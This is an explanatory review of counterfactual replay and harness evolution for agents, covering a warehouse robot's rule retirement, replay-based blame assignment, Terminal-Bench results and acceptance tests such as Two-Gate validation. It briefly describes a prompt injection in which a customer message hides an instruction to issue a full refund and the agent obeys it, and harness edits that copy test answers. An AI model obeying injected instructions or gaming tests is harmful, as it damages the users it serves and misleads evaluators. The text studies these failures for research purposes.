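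## A warehouse robot: re-running an episode without the rule's action

CausalSim has to estimate network conditions that a streaming log leaves out. When a simulator can reproduce a whole episode from its random seed, a more direct test is to run the episode again with one action removed. Ceder, Freitag and Åkesson (2026), in *Teaching a Tree to Recover*, used such re-runs to decide which rules a simulated warehouse robot should keep.

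The robot follows a planned route, and a controller steers it around obstacles. The controller looks only four seconds ahead. If a U-shaped group of pallets or another obstacle missing from the planner's map blocks an aisle, the controller may find no way round, and the robot stops. Depending on the cause, the robot should then plan a new route, wait, or call a person.

### From advice to rules

Every two seconds, a program summarises the robot's situation in a report of about forty fields, such as how long the robot has been stationary and what is blocking its route. A decision tree, which sorts cases by one feature after another, picks an action if one of its trusted rules fits the report. If none fits, the system asks a language model, GPT-6 Luna, which Ceder and colleagues call the teacher. The robot can plan a new route, wait, turn to face the route, rejoin it, call a person, or continue.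 Every action except "continue" is a recovery.

The system stores the teacher's answer as a rule and relies on it once the teacher has given the same answer in two separate episodes. If a later answer contradicts the rule, the system adds a condition that separates the two situations. The conditions use 13 features, each divided into a few ranges. Time stopped, for example, can be none, brief, or at least four seconds. Like the rules from MetaAct's menu, these rules can't easily overfit to a single case, because no feature identifies a particular layout or moment. Across 200 layouts, the system consulted the teacher only 73 to 81 times, mostly in the early ones.

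### Four labels and a threshold

While the robot is running, a progress check counts a recovery as good if the robot advances a metre along its route within five seconds of the recovery ending. This doesn't show whether the robot would have advanced anyway, so after each episode the system replays up to six of the recoveries, replacing one at a time with "continue".

The label depends on how the two runs end. A run is correct if the robot reaches the goal or, when there is no way through, calls a person. Ten control steps take two seconds.

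| Recorded run, with the recovery | Replay, without it | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Fails, or arrives more than 10 steps later | Needed |
| Correct | Arrives within 10 steps of the recorded time | Unnecessary |
| Correct | Arrives more than 10 steps sooner | Harmful |
| Wrong | Correct | Harmful |
| Wrong | Wrong | Unclear |

The system retires a rule once re-runs have shown ten of its recoveries to be unnecessary or harmful and at most one to be needed. The threshold favours keeping rules because a needed recovery usually saves the whole episode, while a harmful one usually only wastes time. The teacher then sees the retired rule's record and gives a new answer for the situation it covered.

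A short calculation shows how strict this is. Suppose a share p of a rule's recoveries are needed, independently of one another, and the rest are unnecessary or harmful. The chance that the rule collects ten bad labels before its second needed one is

(1 − p)^10 × (1 + 10p).

A rule that is never needed is certain to go eventually. The chance of retirement is about 70% for a rule needed one time in ten, 32% for one needed one time in five, and 3% for one needed two times in five. After two needed labels the rule is safe for good, however many useless recoveries follow. (The paper's appendix puts the limit at one needed label in ten, which would still allow a later retirement.)

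### Waiting for pedestrians who were leaving anyway

Early in each run, the teacher met a pedestrian on the route and told the robot to wait. The resulting rule was to wait whenever the robot was moving, was not already waiting, and had a moving obstacle ahead.

Suppose the robot waits, the pedestrian walks on, and the robot reaches its goal after 250 steps (the timings are invented). The robot covers a metre soon after setting off again, so the progress check scores the wait as good. In the replay, the robot continues and relies on the controller to avoid the pedestrian, who walks on as before. The robot arrives after 230 steps, so the wait is labelled "harmful". If it had arrived after 245 steps, the wait would have been labelled "unnecessary".

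In all three runs of the full method, the test labelled ten of the rule's waits unnecessary or harmful and none needed. The system retired the rule at the sixth episode each time. This test would not catch a guard against a failure that never occurs, such as the castling guard, because that guard never acts and so never receives a label.

The trees built without replay kept the rule. With these trees, the robot waited 498 to 517 times over the 200 layouts, compared with 148 times under rules the researchers had written by hand. In some layouts the obstacle never moves, and the robot should give up waiting and call a person, but these trees kept it waiting until time ran out. In other layouts, which combined gates with a wall or a reversed start, waiting used up the time the robot needed to finish.

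### Results with and without replay

Ceder and colleagues compared the full method with two reduced versions. The first, distillation alone, only stored the teacher's answers. The second also showed the teacher how earlier recoveries had scored on the progress check, but ran no replays. They ran each version three times on the same layouts, and the hand-written rules once.

| Version | Correct on 200 learning layouts | Correct on 100 unseen layouts | Waits on the learning layouts |
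|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 197 | 95 | 148 |
| Distillation alone | 192 | 92 | 517 |
| With progress scores, no replay | 194 | 92.7 | 505 |
| Full method | 198 | 94.7 | 351 |

The robot met each learning layout only once, so the first column mostly measures how well rules from earlier layouts worked on later ones. In each of the three runs, the full method got five to seven layouts right that distillation alone got wrong, and never the reverse. A split of six to nil in either direction would occur about 3% of the time if the two versions were equally good and the layouts were independent, but the layouts aren't independent, because one bad rule can cause failures on several. Distillation alone also failed on the same eight layouts every time, so its three runs provide little more evidence than one.

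On the unseen layouts, the full method leads distillation alone by only two or three in 100. Its three runs scored 96, 92 and 96, so the worst did no better than distillation alone, and the spread between runs is larger than the average lead. Three runs are too few to show that replay produced better rules for new layouts, or to distinguish the full method from the hand-written rules, which scored 95.

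A further set of 20 layouts, on which the controller alone always failed, is even less informative. The full method's trees got 18, 19 and 18 right, and the hand-written rules and both reduced versions ended at 18. Only two of the 20 layouts had an obstacle that never moves, so the set barely tests the fault that replay corrected.

The comparison also does not show which part of the method helped, because replay was used both to retire rules and to give the teacher labels to read, and no version did only one of these.

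### Rules that are needed only sometimes

Most of the full method's recoveries were not needed, even after the retirements. The replay labelled 41% needed, 17% unnecessary and 42% harmful, though nearly all the harmful ones only delayed the robot. Of the hand-written rules' recoveries, 67% were needed. The gap was widest for waiting. About one in five of the trees' waits was needed, compared with three in four of the hand-written rules' waits. By the calculation above, a rule needed that often would survive about two times in three.

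However, the share of needed recoveries is not a good overall score. The trees triggered more needless recoveries than the hand-written rules, but on the learning layouts they got the robot to the goal 24 to 33 steps sooner, because they planned a way round a wall before the robot had stopped. They could do this because the report compares the route with the true map, which includes obstacles unknown to the planner. A real robot would first have to detect those obstacles.

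Retiring a rule is also a blunt response when the rule helps in some situations and hurts in others. In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used paired replays to predict when a recovery is worthwhile. Their agent does household tasks in a text simulation and sometimes receives an outdated description of its surroundings. They ran the agent twice from the same state, once with a fresh look at the surroundings and once without. The look counts as a rescue if it turns failure into success and as a harm if it does the reverse. The average effect is the rescue rate minus the harm rate, so it can be near zero even when rescues and harms are both common.

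They then trained a program to request a fresh look only when the current state resembled states where looking had helped. On 300 test episodes, the program raised the number of successes from 211 to 220. It never requested a look in an episode where the agent's information was correct.

### What a label depends on

A label is meaningful only if the replay matches the recording up to the removed action. The warehouse simulation doesn't always do this, because the controller has at most half a second to calculate each movement, and when it reaches that limit, the result depends on what else the computer is doing. The system therefore compares each replay with the recording frame by frame and discards the label if they differ before the removed action. On an otherwise idle laptop, 98% to 99% of the learned trees' replays passed this check. Ceder and colleagues say that limiting the number of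 calculation steps instead of the time would make replays exact.

Other simulators drift much more. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues, 2021) reports that when identical scenes were repeated in the driving simulator CARLA, positions deviated by up to 59 centimetres from their average. Deviations stayed within one centimetre only if the computer was at most 75% busy and the run stopped at the first collision. With that much drift, discarding bad replays would remove many labels, possibly the most important ones, since a controller is most likely to run out of time in difficult situations. The frame-by-frame check also can't detect drift after the removed action, because the two runs are supposed to differ from then on.

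Events after the removed action also affect the label. The replay answers every report with "continue" for another 50 steps (ten seconds), then hands over to the hand-written rules. If the robot originally made two recoveries within ten seconds, the replay removes both, so the first may look necessary when only the second was. A recovery can also look unnecessary only because the hand-written rules recover the robot after the handover. The labels therefore depend partly on the hand-written rules, even though the learned tree is supposed to match those rules without access to them.

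Even a perfect replay tests only whether an action was necessary in one episode. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a simulated vehicle that crashes among several obstacles. Removing obstacle 3 alone doesn't prevent the crash, but removing obstacles 1 and 3 together does. Similarly, if either of two recoveries could have saved the robot, removing them one at a time would make both look unnecessary.

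A rule can also be needed in every recorded failure without generalising to new cases. Rule A, the delivery agent's list of old case numbers, would be labelled needed in all 12, because without its refusal each parcel would go to a closed depot.

The replay also assumes that other people would behave the same way after a different action. Waymo faced this problem when it simulated what its cars would have done if the safety driver had not taken over. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, describe a car that brakes for a pedestrian near a crossing until its safety driver speeds it up again. In a simulation without the takeover, the car keeps slowing, and a recorded vehicle behind it drives into it. A real driver would probably have braked. When such an overlap appeared, Waymo replaced the recorded motion with a model of how people avoid collisions.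 This addresses the same fault that arises when a trace is replayed even though the new rule would have changed it.

### Retired rules that came back

Removing a bad rule doesn't stop the teacher from proposing it again. In three runs of a separate experiment, the robot drove each of eight layouts six times in a row, starting with an empty tree. Correct endings fell from 20 of 24 on the first visit to 18 of 24 on every later visit.

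The failures came from three layouts with gates, where the robot kept waiting for pedestrians until its time ran out. Replay labelled the recoveries there harmful 179 times and needed 17 times, and the system retired the waiting rule in eight of the nine runs. The teacher tended to repeat its answer when queried about the same situation, and in two runs it re-taught the retired rule on the next visit. Its prompt contained the rule's bad record, so showing a language model the evidence did not reliably keep the rule out. The system stops relying on that part of the tree after three re-teachings, but it then has to keep querying the teacher.

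### Causal Agent Replay and random outputs

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) applies a similar test to software agents. In one example, a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. Issuing the refund did the damage, but the agent made its mistake one step earlier, when it decided to issue it.

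Shah's tool can change a step in five ways: draw a new action from the same model, force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the history the agent sees, or switch to another model from that step on. Replacing a robot's recovery with "continue" corresponds to forcing an action. But a language model may respond differently each time, so a single re-run is weak evidence. The tool therefore continues from the changed step many times and compares the share of bad outcomes.

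In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) measured how misleading a single re-run can be. They took 62 failed runs of agents doing back-office work, restored each to a random step, repeated the agent's own action and let the agent continue. 27.7% of these continuations succeeded, so a useless correction tested once would look like a repair more than a quarter of the time. Their benchmark therefore subtracts the success rate after the original action from the success rate after the correction, with five continuations of each. In one case, the original action led to three successes and the proposed correction to none.

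*CausalFlow* (2026), a related method, counts a step as responsible for a failure if replacing it leads to success in at least one of several attempts, each with a different replacement. This works when the re-run is deterministic. If useless replacements succeeded by luck 27.7% of the time, five of them would produce at least one success in about 80% of cases.

Randomness also makes it harder to locate the mistake, because a new action at one step leads to new actions at every later step. Suppose an agent looks up an order, makes a refund decision that goes wrong 60% of the time, and then carries the decision out. Redrawing the decision in a failed run prevents the failure 40% of the time, and so does redrawing the harmless lookup, because the agent then makes the decision again. Redrawing the last step changes nothing. Shah blames the latest step at which a redraw has a statistically clear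 effect, which here is the decision.

That rule can't divide the blame when a failure requires two mistakes. In one of Shah's test models, the run fails only if two steps both go wrong, and each goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn. Keeping both original mistakes makes failure certain. Redrawing only the second step lowers the failure rate to 30%, a drop of 70 percentage points. Redrawing the first step also redraws the second and lowers the rate to 9%, a drop of 91 points. The two drops total 161 points, even though redrawing both steps removes only 91.

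To avoid this double counting, Shah uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing credit. It averages, over every possible order of the steps, how much the failure rate rises when the tool keeps a step's original action instead of redrawing it. Keeping either of the two original mistakes raises the rate from 9% to 30%, and keeping the other as well raises it to 100%. Each step comes first in half the orders, so its share is the average of 21 and 70 points, or 45.5. Shah's tool estimated 44 and 45. The same calculation could share credit between two robot recoveries that looked unnecessary when examined one at a time, but it would need many more replays.

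Shah validated the tool only on small invented models with known answers, and demonstrated it using mock tools with no real side effects. Pakhomov and Nijkamp add that Shah does not report how often a replay repeats the recorded actions. In a small test, they sent the same requests again, with the same random seed, to a model hosted by another company, and none of the four comparable replies matched the original. A model on a system they controlled reproduced all 34 calls.

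Once two runs diverge, they soon have little in common. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), researchers removed a web agent's chosen action from its list of options and reran it. At the next step, the two runs chose the same action in only 28.1% of pairs. We can still compare final outcomes over many repeats, but *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) notes that averaging cannot generally remove a systematic shift. For example, if every restored copy has the wrong date, a hundred repeats will all contain the same error.

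Physical disturbances call for repeated runs too. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) restored simulated robot arms to saved moments and continued from each moment 4 to 16 times with small random disturbances. They first checked that a restored arm repeated its original run when the disturbances were off. In one set of 66 failed runs, only 14 contained a moment from which continuing would probably have succeeded. The number rose to 34 when they also allowed a scripted recovery, which froze the arm, released its grip if necessary and pulled back. In other settings, the same script made success less likely.

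## Harness evolution on Terminal-Bench: testing on unseen tasks

Luck can make a single re-run misleading, and it matters even more when a system tries many changes and keeps those that score better, as harness evolution does. A harness is the prompts, tools, memory and control code that make a language model an agent. In the usual loop, as *RRSI* (2026) describes it, the agent attempts a fixed set of tasks, and a language model reads the records and proposes new versions of the harness. The system runs these on the same tasks, and the best one becomes the starting point for the next round. The language model inside the agent stays the same.

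The synthesised rule can therefore be anything from a sentence of advice to a new tool. Much of the evidence comes from Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 tasks such as building an old program or recovering a damaged database. An agent carries out each task by typing commands, and tests check the result.

### Re-running the unchanged agent

Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of solving each of 100 tasks. On the first run it fails about 40. If the system makes an edit that has no effect and reruns the agent only on those 40 tasks, about 24 will pass, and the edit will appear to have fixed 60% of the failures. Rerunning the unedited agent on the same 40 tasks as a control exposes the error. It will also pass about 24, so the edit shows no improvement.

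Replaying the successes cannot replace this control, because about 24 of the 60 tasks that passed the first time will fail the second time. The useless edit will then seem to have repaired 24 tasks and broken 24 others. A check that tolerated no regressions would reject it, but it would also reject most good edits.

The average success rate also can't replace the control. Suppose half of 100 tasks have a 90% chance of success and the other half have a 30% chance. The average is still 60%, and about 40 tasks fail, but 35 of those come from the harder half. Only about 15 of the 40 (37.5%) will pass on a second attempt.

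Picking the best of several versions has a similar effect, even when every version runs on the whole set, because the highest score is usually partly luck. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had small language models rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scored higher. When rewrites were scored on 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points above the accuracy on separate questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Scoring the first and final instructions again on 64 unused questions removed the bias on average, but a single estimate was still off by about 6 points.

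A lucky score also distorts later decisions. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) reports three candidates that scored 0.316, 0.327 and 0.323 when the system accepted them, but 0.282, 0.288 and 0.305 when re-measured. In another run, a lucky score became the one to beat, and the system rejected the next eight candidates although their scores were within noise of it. The remedy was to re-measure each accepted harness before judging the next candidate. The system in *Forging More Tasks into Better Harnesses* (2026) does this routinely by running the current harness beside its candidates on every new batch of tasks.

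### Evolution against repeated attempts

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked whether harness evolution does better than trying each task several times. They tested an evolution method called AHE, after switching off a component that fetches ready-made harnesses from outside. Every approach started from a harness with a single command-line tool and had five attempts per task. AHE spread these attempts across five versions of the harness, each of which tried every task once.

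With test results as feedback, harness evolution averaged 75.8% on a single attempt across two models, compared with 72.9% for the starting harness and 86.0% for choosing among parallel attempts.

The last figure depends heavily on using the tests to select a successful attempt, since a task counted as solved if any of the five attempts passed. An agent with a 60% chance of solving each task would score about 99% this way without having improved. The evolved harness had only one attempt at each task. Someone with a new task and no tests could still use the evolved harness, but could not identify a successful attempt among five as reliably.

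It is fairer to count a task as solved by evolution if any of the five harness versions solved it. By that measure, evolution solved 83.2% of tasks with Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.3% with GPT-5.4, compared with 84.8% and 87.1% for five attempts with the starting harness. Changing the harness between attempts made little difference to which tasks could be solved.

Wang and colleagues also withheld the test results from every method, so the agent had to judge its own parallel attempts, and harness evolution had to rely on the agent's assessment of what had gone wrong.

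| Method | No test results, average of three models | With test results, Claude Opus 4.6 | With test results, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness, one attempt | 68.2% | 69.9% | 75.9% |
| Choosing among parallel attempts | 72.3% | 84.8% | 87.1% |
| Revising the previous attempt | 69.3% | 83.1% | 85.4% |
| Harness evolution across all tasks | 67.4% | 73.0% | 78.6% |
| Separate harness for each task | 71.8% | 83.1% | 82.0% |

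Parallel attempts still scored about five points higher, this time without using the tests to choose the winner. Evolution without test results lowered GPT-5.4's score from 75.3% to 69.7%.

*Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) found similar evidence on three other benchmarks, where the advantage of an optimised harness over the original shrank as the number of attempts per task rose to 64 or 128. An evolved harness may mostly raise the chance of success on the first try, which is still useful when attempts are expensive or an agent can't undo its mistakes.

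### What 34 unseen tasks can detect

To test whether the improvements carry over to new tasks, Wang and colleagues divided Terminal-Bench into 45 tasks for evolution, 10 for choosing the best version and 34 for the final test.

| Model | Starting harness | Evolved harness | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.3% | 64.5% | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 72.1% | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4% | 53.0% | −1.4 |
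| Average | 63.2% | 63.2% | 0 |

Doubling the budget from five to ten didn't help Claude Opus 4.6, which went from 63.3% to 63.0%. The paper concludes that evolution is prone to severe overfitting.

I̶t is hard to get that much out of 34 tasks.

 Two runs on 34 tasks make 68 attempts, so one attempt is worth 1.5 points, and the changes of +1.2 and −1.4 each amount to roughly one attempt. If the attempts were independent, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two harnesses that both score about 63% would be

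1.96 × √(2 × 0.63 × 0.37 / 68) ≈ 0.16,

or 16 points for each model. Running both harnesses on the same tasks narrows the margin, because some tasks nearly always pass and others nearly always fail. *HarnessBank* (2026) gives an idea of what remains. With 26 test tasks and three attempts at each, a gain of 5.1 points was only 0.78 standard errors from zero, so a clear result would have needed about 13 points. A real improvement of 5 points could easily have gone unnoticed on Terminal-Bench.

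The choice of version was also noisy. With 10 validation tasks, each task changes the score by 10 percentage points, so the loop may have produced a better harness and then discarded it.

The gain that could disappear on unseen tasks was also small, since evolution had added only about three points to the single-attempt score even on the tasks used to evolve the harness. Wang and colleagues describe many of the edits as general advice, such as producing the required file early and copying fragile data before changing it. Such advice may be useless to a model that already works that way, but it doesn't contain answers to particular tasks.

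A larger test of AHE does show overfitting, and also a small gain on unseen tasks that a test on 34 tasks would probably have missed. In *HarnessCompass*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) evolved harnesses on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and tested them on the other 450, using GPT-5.4 throughout. AHE gained 9 points on the 50 tasks and about 3 on the 450. Their own system, HarnessCompass, bans any edit that names a particular task, test or private function, and requires each rule to state when it applies in terms the agent can check on an unfamiliar task.

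| Harness | 50 tasks used for evolution | 450 unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 54.0% | 51.6% |
| AHE | 63.0% | 54.7% |
| Ban on task-specific edits | 62.0% | 58.4% |
| Ban, plus the agent's own complaints about its harness | 66.0% | 55.8% |
| Full HarnessCompass | 66.0% | 60.4% |

The full system also develops code and written advice separately before merging them. The last two rows have the same score on the tasks used for evolution but differ by 4.6 points on unseen ones, so a replay check could not have distinguished them. AHE was the competing method. Each row reports the result for one evolved harness.

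*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026) reports substantial gains on unseen Terminal-Bench tasks. Models edited their own harness five times, using new tasks from five benchmarks each time, and were then tested on held-out tasks that had played no part in the process. On the held-out Terminal-Bench tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 66.7% to an average of 84.7% over three separate evolutions, and GLM-5.3 rose from 50.6% to 63.2%. Across all five benchmarks, both models gained about 5 points, with confidence intervals that exclude zero.

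The starting point probably explains much of this. Xu began with a 49-line harness that set no limit on the length of a command's output, so one long output could end a task. Fixing such a fault helps on almost any task, seen or unseen. Nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's gain came from runs that had previously crashed or timed out, and its final harness performed about as well as OpenAI's own harness, Codex.

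With a weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna, the score ended 9 points below where it started. Its harness deleted old messages to save space, sometimes including the user's request. Runs grew longer because the agent had lost information it needed, but the model treated the extra length as useless repetition and cut the history further. Xu's loop accepted any version that ran, so no test rejected these changes.

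### Adapting to one game

Wang and colleagues found much larger benefits when the agent adapted its harness to one problem at a time. They tested this on ARC-AGI-3, the puzzle games that OPINE-World learned to play. While playing each game, the agent could write notes, skills and tools for itself. The control was the same agent without these abilities, and both had a limit of 2,000 actions.

Claude Opus 4.8's average score rose from 43.3 to 77.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 21.1 to 38.2, increases of about 80%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored higher in 19 of the 25 games and lower in four. Notes alone raised the two models' averages to 59.3 and 25.9, so tools and skills account for much of the gain.

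In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra had to compare symbols on the screen but misjudged their size. With notes alone, it cleared one of six levels in 1,415 actions. When it could also write tools, it made one that matched the symbols pixel by pixel, and cleared all six levels in 256 actions.

That tool succeeds if it wins this game, whether or not it would help in any other. Rule A, the delivery agent's list of old case numbers, would also be a good rule if the agent only had to redo those 12 bookings. On Terminal-Bench, the harnesses adapted to single tasks often stored facts such as which version of a program to install. These facts help when the agent faces the same task again but are useless on the 34 unseen tasks.

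The two aims also need different controls. For adaptation to one task, a fair comparison is with an agent that has a fixed harness and the same budget for that task, as in the ARC-AGI-3 experiment. For a rule that should transfer, the harness has to be frozen before it is tested on new tasks. Wang and colleagues did not carry the tools from one game to another, so the 80% does not measure transfer.

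A game also gives feedback on progress as the agent plays, which exposes a bad tool quickly. A general-purpose harness may be used on tasks without such feedback, so its designers have to rely on whatever test they ran before accepting it.

### The acceptance tests of Self-Harness and HarnessEvolve

Two papers do more to test on unseen tasks. *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) divides the tasks into a held-in set, whose failures the model reads before proposing edits, and a held-out set, whose records it never sees. *HarnessEvolve* (Jiang, Chu et al., 2026) works through the training tasks in batches of 40 and keeps separate validation and test sets.

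| | Self-Harness | HarnessEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that prompted the edit | Score must not fall | Score must not fall |
| Other tasks checked before acceptance | Held-out score must not fall, and one of the two scores must rise | Score may fall by at most 2.5 points on each of the two previous batches |
| Inspection for copied answers | None | A language model reads the edit |
| Choice of final version | Last accepted version | Best score on the validation set |
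| Did the final test tasks influence selection? | Yes | No |

Self-Harness groups failures by cause and asks the model for several small edits, each aimed at one cause. It runs every task twice with the current harness and twice with each candidate, then merges the edits that pass. Most of the accepted edits are general. One tells the agent to create a first version of the required file early, and another interrupts the agent after 50 tool messages if it seems stuck.

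The rule is less strict than it looks. If an edit does nothing, each score is as likely to rise as to fall by chance. Ignoring ties, both scores rise a quarter of the time, and the system accepts the edit. With several candidates per round, a useless one will often get through. A stricter rule may not fix this, since none of the stricter rules Hu and Tang tried did reliably better over a whole run than simply keeping the higher score.

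All nine combinations of model and benchmark improved on the held-out tasks.

| Held-out score, before and after Self-Harness | MiniMax M2.5 | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 40.5% → 61.9% | 23.8% → 38.1% | 42.9% → 57.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 34.8% → 40.9% | 18.2% → 39.4% | 48.5% → 50.0% |
| AppWorld (tasks across several apps) | 45.6% → 55.0% | 20.0% → 44.4% | 41.1% → 77.8% |

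These scores helped determine which edits were kept, so they are not a held-out test in the sense used so far. Hiding the tasks' records from the model prevents it from tailoring edits to those tasks, as hidden test suites do for patches, but an edit can still be kept because it scored well by luck. The acceptance rule also makes a fall in the held-out score unlikely, so nine improvements out of nine are weaker evidence than they seem.

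The size of each gain matters more. GLM-5's gain on SWE-bench Verified is one extra success in 66 attempts. Its gain on AppWorld is 66 extra successes in 180 attempts, far too many to be explained by lucky selection. The Terminal-Bench gains are in between. The Terminal-Bench percentages imply 21 held-out tasks, so MiniMax M2.5's 21-point gain is nine extra successes in 42 attempts.

*When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026), which presents a competing system, re-tested Self-Harness with three random seeds. On office-type tasks with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the held-out score rose from 38.0% to 41.3%, a gain about as large as the variation between seeds. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) avoids the selection problem by keeping the test tasks on a separate server until the system has named its final harness.

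HarnessEvolve first gives the agent each training question with its correct answer, to obtain a successful run. A second agent rejects runs that merely repeat the answer. The system then looks for the first step where each failed run diverges from the successful one, and treats that step as the likely cause of the failure.

The system is given the answers and could easily copy them into its edits, so each edit goes through a leakage inspection. A language model scores how far the edit embeds failed questions and their answers, from 0 to 1. The inspection blocks any edit that scores above 0.8 or adds more than five worked examples to any one file. The optimiser can revise a blocked edit up to three times.

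An edit that passes goes on to the replay. Jiang and colleagues say the edit must improve the score on the current batch, but they set the required margin to zero, so a tie is enough. An edit with no effect can therefore pass, as the castling guard did when the loop accepted any score that had not fallen. On each of the two previous batches, the score may drop by up to 2.5 points, or one task in 40.

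These results are better evidence of transfer than those of Self-Harness because the test set was used only at the end. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scores rose from 86.5% to 92.9% on SearchQA, from 62.8% to 70.9% on OfficeQA and from 44.3% to 76.4% on SpreadsheetBench. On the company's own questions about core networks, a fine-tuned Qwen model's score rose from 43.4% to 86.9%. None of these results are from Terminal-Bench, and each test set came from the same collection as the training tasks, so a harness could score well by fitting the conventions of that collection.

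Removing the inspection for leakage and excess examples lowered the core-network score from 86.9% to 80.1%. This suggests the inspection keeps out some harmful shortcuts, though the result comes from one model on one benchmark. Removing the comparison with successful runs had a much larger effect, lowering the score to 57.8%. Jiang and colleagues did not test the system without the replay of earlier batches, so its contribution is unknown.

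Replaying old cases can also miss damage to kinds of task missing from the sample. In a later stage of Xu's experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol adapted its harness to a new benchmark, and each round included 20 tasks it had already solved. Its last edit added a rule that made it impossible to complete one category of tasks in GAIA2, one of the original five benchmarks. None of the 20 old tasks belonged to that category, and the GAIA2 score fell from 47% to 38%.

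## Two-Gate validation: a statistical rule for accepting a change

Self-Harness can accept an edit that does nothing. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter rule, Two-Gate validation. The paper proves an upper limit on how often the rule accepts an edit that makes the agent worse, but this guarantee requires far more data than most systems collect.

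### Gains on failures and losses on successes

An agent's overall score is its average reward per task, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the agent fails a share Z of its tasks, an edit changes the overall score by

Z × (average gain on failed tasks) + (1 − Z) × (average change on successful tasks).

Suppose an agent fails 20 tasks in 100. An edit that repairs half of the failures and breaks 15% of the successes repairs ten tasks and breaks twelve, so the score falls, changing by 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.10 − 0.12 = −0.02. Replaying only the past failures would show the ten repairs but miss the twelve tasks that the edit broke.

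Because an agent's results vary between runs, Cai and colleagues weight each task by its chance of failure. A task the agent fails 30% of the time counts 30% as a failure and 70% as a success. To provide the control needed for harness evolution, they also rerun both versions of the agent on every test task instead of using the recorded failure as the old version's score.

### The two gates

Two-Gate validation estimates two quantities from new runs and compares each with a threshold chosen in advance.

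- The contribution from failures, which is Z times the average gain on them, must be at least τ.
- The average size of the change on successes, counting rises and falls alike, must be at most δ.

The thresholds must also satisfy

τ − ε_L − (1 − Z + ε_Z)(δ + ε_D) > 0,

where Z is the estimated failure rate and ε_L, ε_D and ε_Z are the margins of error for the contribution from failures, the change on successes and the failure rate. In effect, the rule assumes that the whole permitted change on successes is a loss, and requires the gain on failures to outweigh it.

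If the measurements are exact, the average gain on failures must exceed (1 − Z)δ/Z. At Z = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, this threshold is 0.04/0.2 = 0.20. Margins of error of 0.01 for the contribution and the failure rate, and 0.02 for the change on successes, raise it to about 0.33. The threshold rises steeply as failures become rarer.

| Failure rate | Average gain on failures required, with δ = 0.05 and exact measurements |
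|---|---|
| 50% | Above 0.05 |
| 20% | Above 0.20 |
| 10% | Above 0.45 |
| 5% | Above 0.95 |
| 4% | Above 1.20, which is impossible |

It takes many runs to measure the size of a change on a single task. Suppose an edit has no effect, and both versions of the agent solve a task half the time. With one run each, their results differ half the time, so the measured size of the change averages 0.5 although the true change is zero. With m runs of each version, this upward bias is at most 1/√(2m), or about 0.41 for three runs and 0.05 for 200. The bias makes the rule more likely to reject good edits but no more likely to accept bad ones.

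A small average change can also come from severe damage to a few tasks. A mean change of 0.05 could mean complete failure on one kind of task that makes up 5% of the successes, like the GAIA2 category that Xu's loop broke. Cai and colleagues describe a stricter version that limits the average change among the most affected tasks, but it needs a larger sample.

### The guarantee and its assumptions

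The left side of the condition on the thresholds is a guaranteed minimum gain. Cai and colleagues prove that the chance of accepting an edit whose true gain is below this minimum is at most a chosen risk. Over a series of updates, both the risks and the guaranteed gains add up, even though later edits depend on earlier ones.

The risk is the chance, at each step, that the system accepts an edit that falls short. This differs from the share of accepted edits that fall short, which can be much higher. If the risk is 5% and the system accepts one candidate in ten, up to half of the accepted edits could fall short.

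The proof assumes that tasks come from a fixed distribution, which the agent's behaviour does not alter. If users replace 3% of their tasks with a new kind, the average score can move by up to 0.03, enough to cancel a guaranteed gain of 0.02. The test must also use failures that the language model was not given when it wrote the edit. Each time it accepts an edit, the system must collect new records, because the old ones describe the previous agent and have already influenced the choice of the current one.

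### Why the rule stops working near a perfect score

An agent that fails 4% of its tasks, and scores zero on those and one on the rest, can gain at most 0.04. With δ = 0.05, the rule sets aside 0.96 × 0.05 = 0.048 for possible losses. It therefore rejects even an edit that repairs every failure and changes nothing else. In general, the rule can accept an edit only while the current score is below

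1 − (1 − Z)δ − ε,

where ε combines several errors of measurement. Cai and colleagues call this limit a performance ceiling. It is a limit on what the rule can verify, and the agent itself may still be able to improve.

They also propose an alternative, Measured-margin validation, which subtracts the losses measured on successes plus a margin of error, instead of the full allowance. The perfect repair can then pass if the measurements are precise enough. Measured-margin validation accepts every edit that Two-Gate accepts on the same data with matching allowances.

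That precision requires more data and more runs as the remaining gap u to a perfect score shrinks. For an edit that closes half the gap, Cai and colleagues show that a test succeeds if the numbers of failures, stored records and runs per task each grow roughly as 1/u². Halving the gap then quadruples all three and multiplies the total number of runs by about 16.

They also prove that the number of runs must grow for any reliable test, which in the worst case needs an average of at least Z/(10u) runs of the edited agent. At Z = 0.2 and u = 0.001 that is only 20 runs, so the bound shows how the number of runs grows but gives little indication of how many are actually needed.

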